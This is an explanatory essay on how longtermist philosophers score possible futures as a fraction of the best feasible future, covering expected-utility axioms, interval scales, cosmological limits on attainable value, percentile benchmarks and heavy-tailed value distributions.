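# Measuring the success of the long-run future as a fraction of the best attainable future

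## What does it mean to say a future achieves a fraction of the best one?

Some philosophers who study the long-run future score possible futures as a percentage of the best one humanity could reach. Human extinction scores zero, and a future half as good as the best one scores 50%. The practice comes from longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Longtermists have mostly worried about catastrophes, above all extinction, but they can also use this scale to ask how well humanity will do if it survives, compared with how well it could have done.

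In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects that if it survives, its future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. He thinks a future could be wonderful by present standards and still score that low. One example in the series is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, with war gone and the Earth a natural paradise, but humanity is confined to about one solar system.

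If the chance of survival is 80% and the value of a surviving future is 10%, then raising that value to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of extinction, since 0.8 × 0.125 and 1 × 0.1 both equal 0.1. This comparison depends on the figure for value, so it matters what that figure is a percentage of.

### The scale and its thresholds

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill define the scale in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series. Extinction, where the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has a value of 0. A best feasible future has a value of 1. They define this as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, rather than the best future that physics allows, which means they don't need to find the outright maximum.

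A percentile is a position in a ranking, so a runner at the 99th percentile of a marathon finished ahead of 99% of the field. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of humanity's possible futures, which means that if history ran ten thousand times, about one run would go at least that well. A few possible futures are better still, so a score can in principle exceed 1.

A near-best future, or "eutopia", is worth at least 0.9 of the benchmark, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to either threshold. On their definitions, going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second change crosses the mostly-great threshold.

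### Where the numbers come from

That last claim requires more than a ranking. If we know only the order of the futures from worst to best, we can assign them any numbers that rise in that order. We could score extinction, common-sense utopia and a flourishing galaxy as 0, 1 and 2, or as 0, 1 and a million, so it would be meaningless to say that one step is as large as another. The usual way to measure the distances is to ask about gambles.

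The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Suppose you like Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which you would be equally happy with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam or a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, or 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

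This is also the lottery's expected value, the average of its possible outcomes with each one weighted by its chance. (A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £500 has an expected value of £5, though nobody who buys one will ever receive £5.)

The method takes for granted that you judge lotteries by their expected value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what would entitle anyone to assume this. They proved that if a ranking of lotteries obeys four axioms, then there is a value function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected value is higher. The axioms are these:

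- Completeness: of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when each becomes one prize in a lottery, with the same chance of the same alternative prize.

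Continuity implies that even a terrible outcome is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is low enough. For example, many people who think no modest gain is worth any risk of death would still cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

The economist Maurice Allais devised a better-known counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so by independence the preference should not flip. Philosophers still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

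Unlike the ranking of holidays, which is somebody's preference, the ranking of futures is supposed to be betterness, which need not match what anyone wants. John Broome argued in *The Coherence of Good* (1991) that betterness conforms to the axioms of expected utility theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise apply the theorem to betterness, and they consider only moral views that satisfy all four axioms. They admit that completeness in particular is a very substantive assumption.

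### Temperature and the missing zero

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change how the lotteries rank. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could therefore have values of 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 0.75 and 1.

We have the same freedom in choosing a temperature scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) used Centigrade and Fahrenheit as examples of interval scales, whose zero is set by convention. It is meaningless to call one reading on such a scale twice another. For example, 20 and 10 degrees Centigrade are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so the first reading is double the second only in Centigrade.

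Ratios of temperature differences, unlike ratios of temperatures, are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is half the rise from 10 to 30, and in Fahrenheit those rises are 18 and 36 degrees, so the first is still half the second. Stevens noticed the same thing about time. One period can last twice as long as another, even though the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any interesting sense.

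### The fraction as a gamble

A fraction of the best is a ratio of differences. Write v for the value function, F for the future in question, B for the best feasible future and E for extinction. Now look for the chance p at which a gamble, with B as the prize and E otherwise, is exactly as good as F for certain. A gamble is worth its expected value, so

p × v(B) + (1 − p) × v(E) = v(F)

and therefore

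p = (v(F) − v(E)) / (v(B) − v(E)).

The numerator is F's gain over extinction, and the denominator is the benchmark's. Adding a constant to every value changes neither gain, and multiplying every value by a positive number changes both in the same proportion, so the fraction is the same on every permissible scale.

Suppose a value function assigns 200 to extinction, 260 to some wonderful future and 1,000 to the best feasible future. The wonderful future's fraction is (260 − 200)/(1,000 − 200), or 7.5%. Dividing every value by ten and adding 80 changes the three values to 100, 106 and 180, but the fraction is still 6/80, or 7.5%. Simply dividing the wonderful future's value by that of the best feasible future would give 26% on the first scale and 59% on the second.

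Giving the wonderful future a score of 7.5% therefore means judging it worse than a gamble with an 8% chance of the best feasible future and a 92% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that low scores are much harder to accept when described this way. If they are right that most good-looking futures fall far short of the best, then a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is better than the certainty of getting a future that merely looks wonderful, for many such futures.

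They add that a person can think the gamble better and hope for it, but still consider it very wrong to run such a risk with other people's lives.

The score depends on how value rises with what a future contains, not just on how much it contains. Suppose the best feasible future contains a hundred times as many lives as a future F, all equally happy. If value rises in proportion to the number of lives, F scores 1%. If it rises with the square root of that number, F scores 10%. Both views rank such futures in the same order when the outcomes are certain, and their rankings differ only when gambles are involved.

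Some people will feel that attitudes to gambles are the wrong way to measure goodness. One possible reply is that "twice as good" has no exact meaning until we define it in terms of gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill simply adopt this definition.

A future can achieve a tiny fraction of the best one and still be good. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse worried that the percentages carry a "missing mood", because a future worth one hundred-thousandth of the best sounds barren. He pointed out that the joy and freedom in it would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

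### What extinction decides

We can take fractions of the future's value without finding an absolute zero of goodness, because that value can be defined as a difference between two outcomes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) makes this point in a footnote to *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make clear, an absolute zero is needed only to give an option an absolute level of value.

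So the objection fails, but using extinction as the zero point still makes a large difference. Futures worse than extinction get negative scores, and the formula sets no limit on how negative they can be. In an illustrative table, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a score of −1 on one moral view and −10,000 on another.

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1. The value of the worst future then determines what chance of the best future, with the worst one otherwise, would be exactly as good as extinction. If the worst future is worth −1, that chance is 50%. At −10,000 it is 99.99%, so a person with that view should prefer extinction to a gamble with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst future.

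Moving the reference point changes every score except the benchmark's own. The wonderful future from before has a value of 260, with extinction at 200 and the benchmark at 1,000. Measured from extinction, it achieves 60/800, or 7.5%, of the best. If the worst feasible future has a value of −600, then measured from there the same future achieves 860/1,600, or about 54%, and would count as mostly great. Both scores rest on the same judgments about futures and gambles, but the first measures how much better the future is than extinction, and the second how much better it is than the worst feasible future.

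Extinction is the natural zero point for comparing efforts to prevent extinction with efforts to improve the futures in which humanity survives, but it is a poor one for anyone who doubts that extinction would be a great loss. Greaves mentions two sources of such doubt: views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering, and some "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. If the best feasible future were exactly as good as extinction, the formula's denominator would be zero and the fraction would be undefined. If the best feasible future were worse than extinction, the formula would give higher scores to worse futures.

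The fraction also depends on what would happen after extinction. In a supplement to the essays, MacAskill and Philip Trammell estimate about an even chance that alien civilisations would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If they would, and would use its resources well, humanity's survival adds less value than it seemed to, because it partly displaces something valuable. In a simple model, MacAskill and Trammell subtract the same amount from the value of the expected future and from that of the best feasible one, which lowers the fraction. For example, subtracting 4 from each turns 10 out of 100 into 6 out of 96.

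### Where the measure could break down

The top of the scale also poses a problem, because the benchmark is among the rarest outcomes. How far it lies above an ordinary future depends on whether value is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate totals and averages. Wealth is heavy-tailed. If somebody with $10 billion joins a hundred people who own $100,000 each, the average rises to about $99 million. Adding the tallest person alive to the same group would barely change its average height. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the value a civilisation can get from a given stock of resources is more like wealth than height.

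The benchmark may be unstable, since a slightly different percentile or estimate of the odds could change a future's score several times over. There may also be no best future, if for every future there is a better one, and "the best" would then need another definition. The gamble reading might be unacceptable because, if common-sense utopia scores low enough, it ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above having that utopia for certain. Many people regard this as fanaticism. Finally, some futures may not fit on one scale, because neither is better and they are not equally good. Completeness would then fail, and there might be no single v to put into the formula.

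## Is there a best attainable future to measure against?

"The best future" could mean the best one conceivable, the best one that physics allows, or the best one with a non-negligible chance of happening. These can differ enormously. An endless civilisation is conceivable, but physics may rule it out. Physics may allow a civilisation that fills billions of galaxies with happy people, but there may be almost no chance that humanity will build it.

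In a forum comment, MacAskill assumed for simplicity that there is a best possible future and a worst possible one, and used a scale from 100% to −100%. If there is no best possible future, it isn't clear what 100% refers to.

### If value has no upper limit

If every extra happy person makes a future better by the same amount, then no conceivable future is the best, because adding one more happy person would always improve it.

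We can sometimes set a benchmark even if there is no best future. If the possible futures had values of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, none of them would be the best, but we could still use 1 as the benchmark, since the values get as close to 1 as we like without passing it. A future worth 0.9 would score 90%. If values rise without limit, there is no such number. Views on which value is bounded avoid this problem, but they have others.

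A future's score shrinks as the benchmark gets better. If extinction is worth 0, a future worth 1,000 scores 10% against a benchmark of 10,000, but 0.01% against a benchmark of ten million. In the limit, as the benchmark grows without bound, every future of finite value scores zero, even one worth a trillion, so common-sense utopia scores the same as extinction.

If the benchmark is instead a conceivable future of infinite value, the score can no longer be defined by a gamble between the benchmark and extinction. Any chance of reaching the benchmark, even one in a googol, gives the gamble infinite expected value, which makes it better than every finite future. If the chance is zero, the gamble is certain extinction, which is worse than any future worth having. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as a given finite future, which violates the continuity axiom and leaves that future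 without a score. Futures of infinite value don't get a score either, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined.

Anyone who thinks that value is unbounded therefore has to find a limit somewhere else, and physics is the obvious place to look.

### How much could physics allow?

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value humanity can achieve is finite unless current physics is fundamentally wrong. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a given volume can hold only a finite amount of information. They calculate that the region humanity could reach in the next 100,000 years could store about 10^134 bits. That many bits have a finite number of possible arrangements, so if each arrangement has a finite value, at least one has the highest value.

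They use economic growth to show how soon such limits could matter. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would be 10^860 times its present size. The galaxy has enough mass to make only about 4 × 10^40 human bodies. If each of those people produced a million dollars of value a year for all 100,000 years, the annual return on everything humanity could invest today would be about 0.08%. If each produced a googol dollars a year, the return would be only about 0.3%.

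The argument assumes a single universe, unavoidable thermodynamic limits, and values that depend on the physical world or on what physical brains can conceive of. Sandberg and Manheim think these assumptions are likely, but they don't claim that the alternatives have zero probability.

A finite ceiling is enough to make the fraction meaningful, but calculating the fraction also requires knowing how high the ceiling is. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He estimated that it contains 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. Computers powered by the stars could run far more simulated people. He assumed that a star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human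 brain needs 10^17, which gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in total.

Both figures assume that the extra lives would be worth living. The larger one also assumes that advanced nanotechnology works roughly as its advocates have outlined, and that a simulated mind has experiences like ours. If these assumptions hold, and value is proportional to the number of equally happy lives, then a supercluster full of biological humans achieves only a quadrillionth of the value that the same stars could support.

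Bostrom meant these numbers as lower bounds. He left out most of the reachable universe, partly because aliens are more likely to have settled parts of a larger region first. A lower bound was enough for his argument that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than a long head start. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. But a lower bound is less useful in a denominator, because it gives only an upper bound on the percentage that other futures score.

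In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) looked for an upper bound instead. Because the expansion of space between groups of galaxies is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Everything nearer makes up the affectable universe, which Ord estimates to contain about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

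Moorhouse and MacAskill use figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars. They conclude that on a linear view, where the greatest attainable value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but went no further would score only one 20-billionth. This assumes that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at the speed of light. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of that speed would cover a tenth of the distance and so reach a thousandth of the matter, or about 20 million galaxies. The same society in the Milky Way would then achieve one 20-millionth of the maximum instead of one 20-billionth. The date of departure matters much less. By Ord's figures, waiting 50 million years would put about 1% of the affectable universe out of humanity's reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%.

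The number of galaxies also doesn't determine how much value they could hold. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or a thin gas between the galaxies, and we may be unable to use either. On the other hand, stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole could convert 5.7% of it to energy. Erasing a bit of information also takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited 500 billion years for the universe to cool might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. Ord warns that other limits may apply long before then, and that other researchers have questioned whether waiting would help. If simulated minds are what matters, the doubt about waiting is enough to make the benchmark uncertain by a factor of a trillion.

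### How the ceiling could disappear

Ord's boundary depends on the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, in which dark energy has a constant density and drives the accelerating expansion of space. In this model w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, is −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, humanity can still reach only a finite number of galaxies. If w is between −1/3 and 0, the acceleration stops and travellers could reach as many galaxies as they liked, given enough time. If w is below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and the future is much shorter than the standard model implies.

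Recent observations have made this less hypothetical. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps how galaxies are distributed through space, and its results, combined with other data, suggest that dark energy changes over time. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) puts the evidence at up to 4.2 sigma, meaning that if dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy this large only about once in 40,000 times. But the figure depends heavily on which catalogue of exploding stars researchers combine with the DESI data.

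If dark energy changes over time, that could raise or lower the limit on what is attainable. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which dark energy decays. Within that model, the data gave a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end in the collapse of the universe. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026) includes a model in which the acceleration is temporary and the expansion then slows forever without reversing, which would remove the limit on how many galaxies humanity could reach. So far, the evidence for that model over the standard one ranges from inconclusive to weak.

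Even unlimited travel might not bring unlimited value. Ord points out that most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it, and that an expanding civilisation would eventually run into others on all sides. But he doesn't rule out a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson for spreading finite energy over infinite computation, and perhaps an infinitely long life.

An infinite universe wouldn't be a problem in itself, because the fraction compares gains over extinction, and these can be finite even when the total value of the world is infinite. Suppose that infinitely many happy people live in galaxies that humanity can never affect. The total value is then infinite whatever humanity does. But if humanity's survival adds 40 units of value in one future and 100 in the best one, the first future scores 40%. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend a principle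 that allows this. It compares two worlds by adding up the differences in value at each place or person, provided that the sum is well defined. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* similarly argues that small acts matter in a large but finite world because of the absolute difference they make, rather than their share of everything that happens.

The problem returns if humanity's own choices could have infinite effects. *On infinite ethics* distinguishes two ways this might happen. People might cause infinite effects directly, which would take stranger science than we have now, or they might have an infinite influence that isn't causal, for example if infinitely many near-copies of them elsewhere were making the same decisions. Tarsney and Wilkinson think physical scenarios with infinite predictable effects are improbable but not impossible. They note that the mere possibility of an infinite future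 makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. That possibility would also make any benchmark based on what is physically possible unusable, since every finite future would again score zero or have no score.

### The best with a reasonable chance

A benchmark could instead ignore futures that are too unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord, that shows how much difference this can make. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is

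v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, this comes to 4v, so the expected future is worth four centuries of human existence. At a risk of 0.1% a century, it would be worth 999 centuries.

With a 20% risk in each century, the chance of surviving at least n more centuries is 0.8^n. That chance falls to about one in ten thousand at 41 centuries, so a future at the 99.99th percentile lasts about 41 centuries.

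Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that the Earth could remain habitable for about 500 million years before the Sun makes it too hot for complex life. He calls this an extremely conservative limit on how long civilisation could last, because people might settle elsewhere.

The expected future of four centuries is therefore about 10% of the percentile benchmark but less than a millionth of the five million centuries that a habitable Earth allows. In the model, humanity's chance of lasting that long is less than one in 10^484,000. There is also no best conceivable future in the model, because humanity has some chance of surviving any finite number of centuries, and one more century would always be better.

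All of these scores describe the same expectations about the same futures, and switching between the two finite benchmarks doesn't change which actions are better. In the model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 10% adds half a century of expected value. That is about 1.2% of the percentile benchmark and a ten-millionth of the five-million-century benchmark.

### Whose probabilities?

A percentile depends on a probability distribution, and people disagree about probabilities. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk of extinction is 20% a century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is only 0.1%. Their 99.99th percentile is about 4,600 centuries, because nearly all the very long futures come from that 1% chance. Against this benchmark, a future that lasts 20 centuries scores 0.4%. If they then learn that the risk is 20%, the benchmark falls to 41 centuries and the same future scores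 49%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't want the benchmark to depend on the reader's beliefs in this way. If it were a point on the reader's distribution at the time of reading, nobody could discover that they had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is.

But they also don't want to assume that there is a single objective distribution. A perfectly informed observer's probabilities would be of little help anyway. If the world is deterministic, such an observer would give the actual future a probability of 1. That future would then be at every percentile of the distribution, so it would score 100% even if it were barely better than extinction.

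Their compromise is a "pseudo-objective" distribution. Its probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign, who knows much more than anyone today but still can't predict the results of chaotic processes, in which tiny differences have large effects. This observer would presumably know how dangerous various technologies are, but not the weather on a particular day a century from now. The probabilities cover only what might happen, not which moral view is correct, so each moral view has its own best feasible future.

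The benchmark also has to stay fixed when people act. Suppose an action doubled the value of every century. In the model with a 20% risk, the expected value of the future would rise from four to eight, measured in centuries at their original value, and the 99.99th percentile would rise from 41 to 82. If we recalculated the benchmark, the score would stay at 10%, as if the action had achieved nothing. If we kept the benchmark at 41, the score would rise to 20%. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a benchmark that moves with every improvement to a receding oasis. They want "best feasible future" to keep referring to the same future whatever people do.

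Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 0.1% a century is a more dramatic example. It makes the expected future about 250 times as long, but it also raises the 99.99th percentile to about 9,200 centuries, so the recalculated score only goes from 10% to 11%. Against the old benchmark of 41 centuries, the new expected future scores about 2,400%. That reflects the size of the improvement, but it's odd to call 41 centuries the best feasible future if people can do so much better. A well-informed observer might avoid this problem by including the chance of such an action in the original distribution. If the chance of success were large enough, the benchmark would have been much higher from the start.

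### Outcomes too unlikely to matter

Another advantage of a percentile over the outright maximum is that extremely unlikely outcomes barely affect it. Suppose people a hundred years from now conclude that their world is 50% as good as the best it could have been. Then somebody notices that there had been a 10^-1,000,000 chance of an outcome five times better than the supposed maximum. Measured against the new maximum, their world scores only 10%.

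The discovery hardly affects the expected value. If the old maximum was worth 100, the new one is worth 500 and adds 500 × 10^-1,000,000 to the expected value. Making the new outcome even less likely would bring its contribution closer to zero, but the score would stay at 10% as long as the outcome remained possible. A drop from 50% to 10% could therefore mean that the world is a fifth as good, or only that somebody has thought of a better but extremely unlikely outcome.

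The 99.99th percentile handles this case well, because adding so little probability to the top of the distribution barely moves it. But a similar jump can still occur when the probability of an extraordinary outcome crosses 0.01%. Suppose the best ordinary outcomes are worth 100 and have a combined chance of 1%, and an extraordinary outcome worth 500 has a chance of 0.009%. The benchmark is 100, so a world worth 50 scores 50%. If the chance of the extraordinary outcome is instead 0.011%, with the difference taken from the outcomes worth 100, the benchmark becomes 500 and the same world scores 10%, even though the expected value rises by only 0.008.

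If there are no large gaps between the values of possible outcomes, a small change in their probabilities will usually shift the benchmark only slightly. How much the choice of percentile matters depends on how heavy-tailed the distribution of value is.

Infinite value can make the benchmark jump from finite to infinite, and no smoothing can remove that jump. If the chance of an infinitely good future is one in a million, the 99.99th percentile can still be finite, and ordinary futures keep their scores. If the chance is one in a thousand, the benchmark is infinite and ordinary futures lose their scores. Nothing about infinite value makes one in ten thousand the natural threshold, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition also leaves open exactly how much the imaginary observer knows.

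A percentile benchmark also fails to distinguish what humanity is unlikely to do from what it is unable to do. A student who could easily get full marks, but has only a one-in-a-million chance of revising, isn't doing well just because she matches the best result anyone could reasonably have expected. Likewise, if there is a wonderful way to use the galaxies but almost no chance that people will want it, the benchmark excludes it, and humanity scores higher because of its own lack of interest.

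The claim that an ideal society in the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of a best feasible future uses a physical limit, the 20 billion galaxies, as its measure. But a best feasible future is defined as a percentile of possible futures. The two match only if at least one possible future in ten thousand settles most of the affectable universe and uses it about as well as anyone could. Someone who expects a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, should reject that condition, because reaching half of the galaxies would take 30 billion years even at the speed of light. For that person, a best feasible future lasts about 4,100 years, which is too short for light to cross even a twentieth of the Milky Way. By that standard, an ideal society that filled the whole galaxy would score far more than 100%.

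## How much does the fraction depend on the benchmark when value is heavy-tailed?

Moorhouse and MacAskill could have set the benchmark at the 99.9th or 99.999th percentile instead of the 99.99th. If the value of the future were distributed like height, the choice would hardly matter. A man at the 99.999th percentile of height is only about four centimetres taller than one at the 99.99th. If value were distributed like wealth, the same move up could make the benchmark several times as good, and every future's score would fall by the same factor.

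A few toy distributions show how large this effect can get. Each covers only futures in which humanity survives and measures value as a gain over extinction, so extinction has a value of 0. Real futures may not follow any of these distributions.

### Five factors multiplied together

Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. One bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

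With five factors, the average future is worth (1/2)^5, or about 0.031. The chance that the product exceeds some value x is

1 − x(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24), where L = −ln x.

This chance is one in a thousand when x is 0.477 and one in ten thousand when x is 0.641, so those are the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles. The average future scores 6.5% of the 99.9th percentile, 4.9% of the 99.99th and 3.1% of the maximum, which is 1. Using an even higher percentile as the benchmark would lower the score further, but never below 3.1%.

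The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the chance of a mostly-great future, meaning one worth at least half of the benchmark. That chance is 1.6% if the benchmark is the 99.9th percentile, 0.6% if it is the 99.99th, and 0.08% if it is the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it makes mostly-great futures very unlikely, and they suggest a rough cut-off of 1%. By that cut-off, this model is fussy if the benchmark is the 99.99th percentile but not if it is the 99.9th.

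### Power laws

Unlike the product of five factors, a power law has no maximum. Suppose the worst surviving future is worth 1, and the chance that a future is worth more than v is v^(−a), where a is the tail index. If a is 2, one future in a hundred is worth more than 10, and one in ten thousand is worth more than 100.

The 99.99th percentile is the value B that one future in ten thousand exceeds:

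B^(−a) = 10^(−4), so B = 10^(4/a).

For the 99.999th percentile, the 4 becomes a 5. Each additional nine in the percentile multiplies the benchmark by 10^(1/a), so the benchmark can grow without limit.

If a is greater than 1, the average future is worth a/(a − 1). The futures better than B contribute

(a/(a − 1)) × B^(1 − a)

to that average, so their share of the expected value is B^(1 − a), or 10^(−4(a − 1)/a). Here are the results for four values of the index:

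| Tail index | Benchmark (99.99th percentile) | Average future | Average as a share of the benchmark | Share of expected value above the benchmark | One more nine multiplies the benchmark by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 1.5 | 7% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 1% | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 464 | 3 | 0.65% | 4.6% | 4.6 |
| 1.1 | 4,329 | 11 | 0.25% | 43% | 8.1 |

A future worth exactly half of the 99.99th percentile barely counts as mostly great. If we move the benchmark to the 99.9999th percentile, that future's score falls from 50% to 5% when the index is 2, and to less than 1% when the index is 1.1. In the five-factor model, its score would stay above 32% after the same move.

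At a tail index of 1.1, the best 0.01% of futures account for 43% of the expected value. "Best feasible" is then a misleading name for the benchmark, because so much of the expected value comes from futures that are better than it.

As the tail gets heavier, the expected score falls to a minimum of about 0.25%, at an index of about 1.12, and then rises again because the average starts to grow faster than the benchmark. At an index of 1.01 the average future scores 1.1%, and at 1.001 it scores 10%.

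An index of 1.7 also gives an expected score of 1.1%, but only about 2% of the expected value lies above the benchmark, compared with about 91% for an index of 1.01. Someone who knows only the expected score therefore can't tell whether nearly all the expected value comes from futures too rare to affect the benchmark.

### Why mostly-great futures come out rare

On a power law, the chance of a mostly-great future is the chance of exceeding B/2:

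(B/2)^(−a) = 2^a × B^(−a) = 2^a × 10^(−4).

That is 0.08% when the index is 3, 0.04% when it is 2 and 0.02% when it is 1.1. It stays below 1% for any index below about 6.6. So a power law with a reasonably heavy tail and a benchmark at the 99.99th percentile together imply that mostly-great futures are rare, without any further argument about population ethics or the treatment of digital minds.

The chance depends heavily on which percentile is the benchmark. At the 99.9th percentile, the chance is ten times as high, and it is below 1% only if the index is below about 3.3. At the 99th percentile, it can't be below 1%, because one future in a hundred is at least as good as the benchmark itself.

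Even a fairly light tail can make futures worth more than half the benchmark just as rare. Suppose value follows an exponential distribution, with extinction at zero. Its tail is the usual dividing line between heavy and light. Adding a nine to the benchmark percentile, such as moving from 99.9% to 99.99%, then raises the benchmark by a fixed amount instead of multiplying it. The chance of exceeding half the benchmark is the square root of the chance of exceeding all of it, so if one future in ten thousand exceeds the benchmark, 1% exceed half of it.

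But the result depends on how value is distributed. If value followed a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the benchmark would be 13.7, and more than 99.9% of futures would be mostly great.

The fraction also depends on how much better ordinary futures are than extinction. If we add 98 to the value of every surviving future in the power law with an index of 2, the tail keeps its shape and the differences between surviving futures stay the same. But the worst surviving future is now worth 99, which is half the benchmark's new value of 198, so every surviving future is mostly great. To conclude that mostly-great futures are rare, we therefore need to know how good survival alone is, as well as how heavy the tail is.

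This doesn't refute "No Easy Eutopia", most of which argues that value really is concentrated in a few outcomes. If that is right, the rarity follows. But the small percentages aren't independent evidence for the concentration, because they only restate it using the essay's chosen percentile.

The calculation also simplifies their definitions. They take the percentile over all futures, including those in which humanity goes extinct, but this makes little difference. If a fifth of futures end in extinction and the index is 2, including them lowers the benchmark from 100 to 89. More importantly, their test for fussiness excludes futures in which people try harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best, while the benchmark includes those futures.

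Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity tries hard to find the best future and reaches one worth 1,000. Otherwise value follows the power law with an index of 2. The benchmark is then 1,000. The chance of a mostly-great future is only one in 250,000 if humanity doesn't make that effort, but about 1% overall.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against confusing the probability of hitting a narrow target at random with the probability of hitting it when people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them. People can therefore have a good chance of hitting a target even if it is narrow.

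### When the average future beats the best feasible one

If we multiply many independent factors together, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve. Let the natural logarithm of value have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. The 99.99th percentile of a bell curve is 3.72 standard deviations above its average, so the benchmark is e^(m + 3.72s). The average future is worth e^(m + s²/2). Dividing one by the other gives an expected score of

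e^(s²/2 − 3.72s).

As s grows, this score first falls and then rises. It is 4% when s is 1, 0.4% when s is 2, and 0.1% at its lowest point, where s is 3.72. It reaches 100% when s is about 7.4, which means the average future is as good as the best feasible one. When s is 8, the average future is about nine and a half times as good.

The arithmetic is correct. Beyond that point, the best outcomes raise the average so much that only futures above the 99.99th percentile are as good as the average. A typical future is still far worse than the average. When s is 7.4, half of all futures score less than about a trillionth.

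A standard deviation of 7.4 in the natural logarithm is 3.2 orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of futures are within a factor of 1,700 of the median. That is a lot of uncertainty, but Bostrom's two estimates of how many people the Virgo Supercluster could support differ by 15 orders of magnitude. A wide spread alone doesn't guarantee a low expected score. If there were only two possible futures, one with each of those populations, and they were equally likely, the better one would be the benchmark and the expected score would be about 50%.

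The average can overtake the benchmark even when value has a maximum. In the model that multiplies factors between 0 and 1, this happens at about 120 factors. No future can be worth more than 1, but with that many factors the average and the 99.99th percentile are both so far below 1 that the maximum has little effect.

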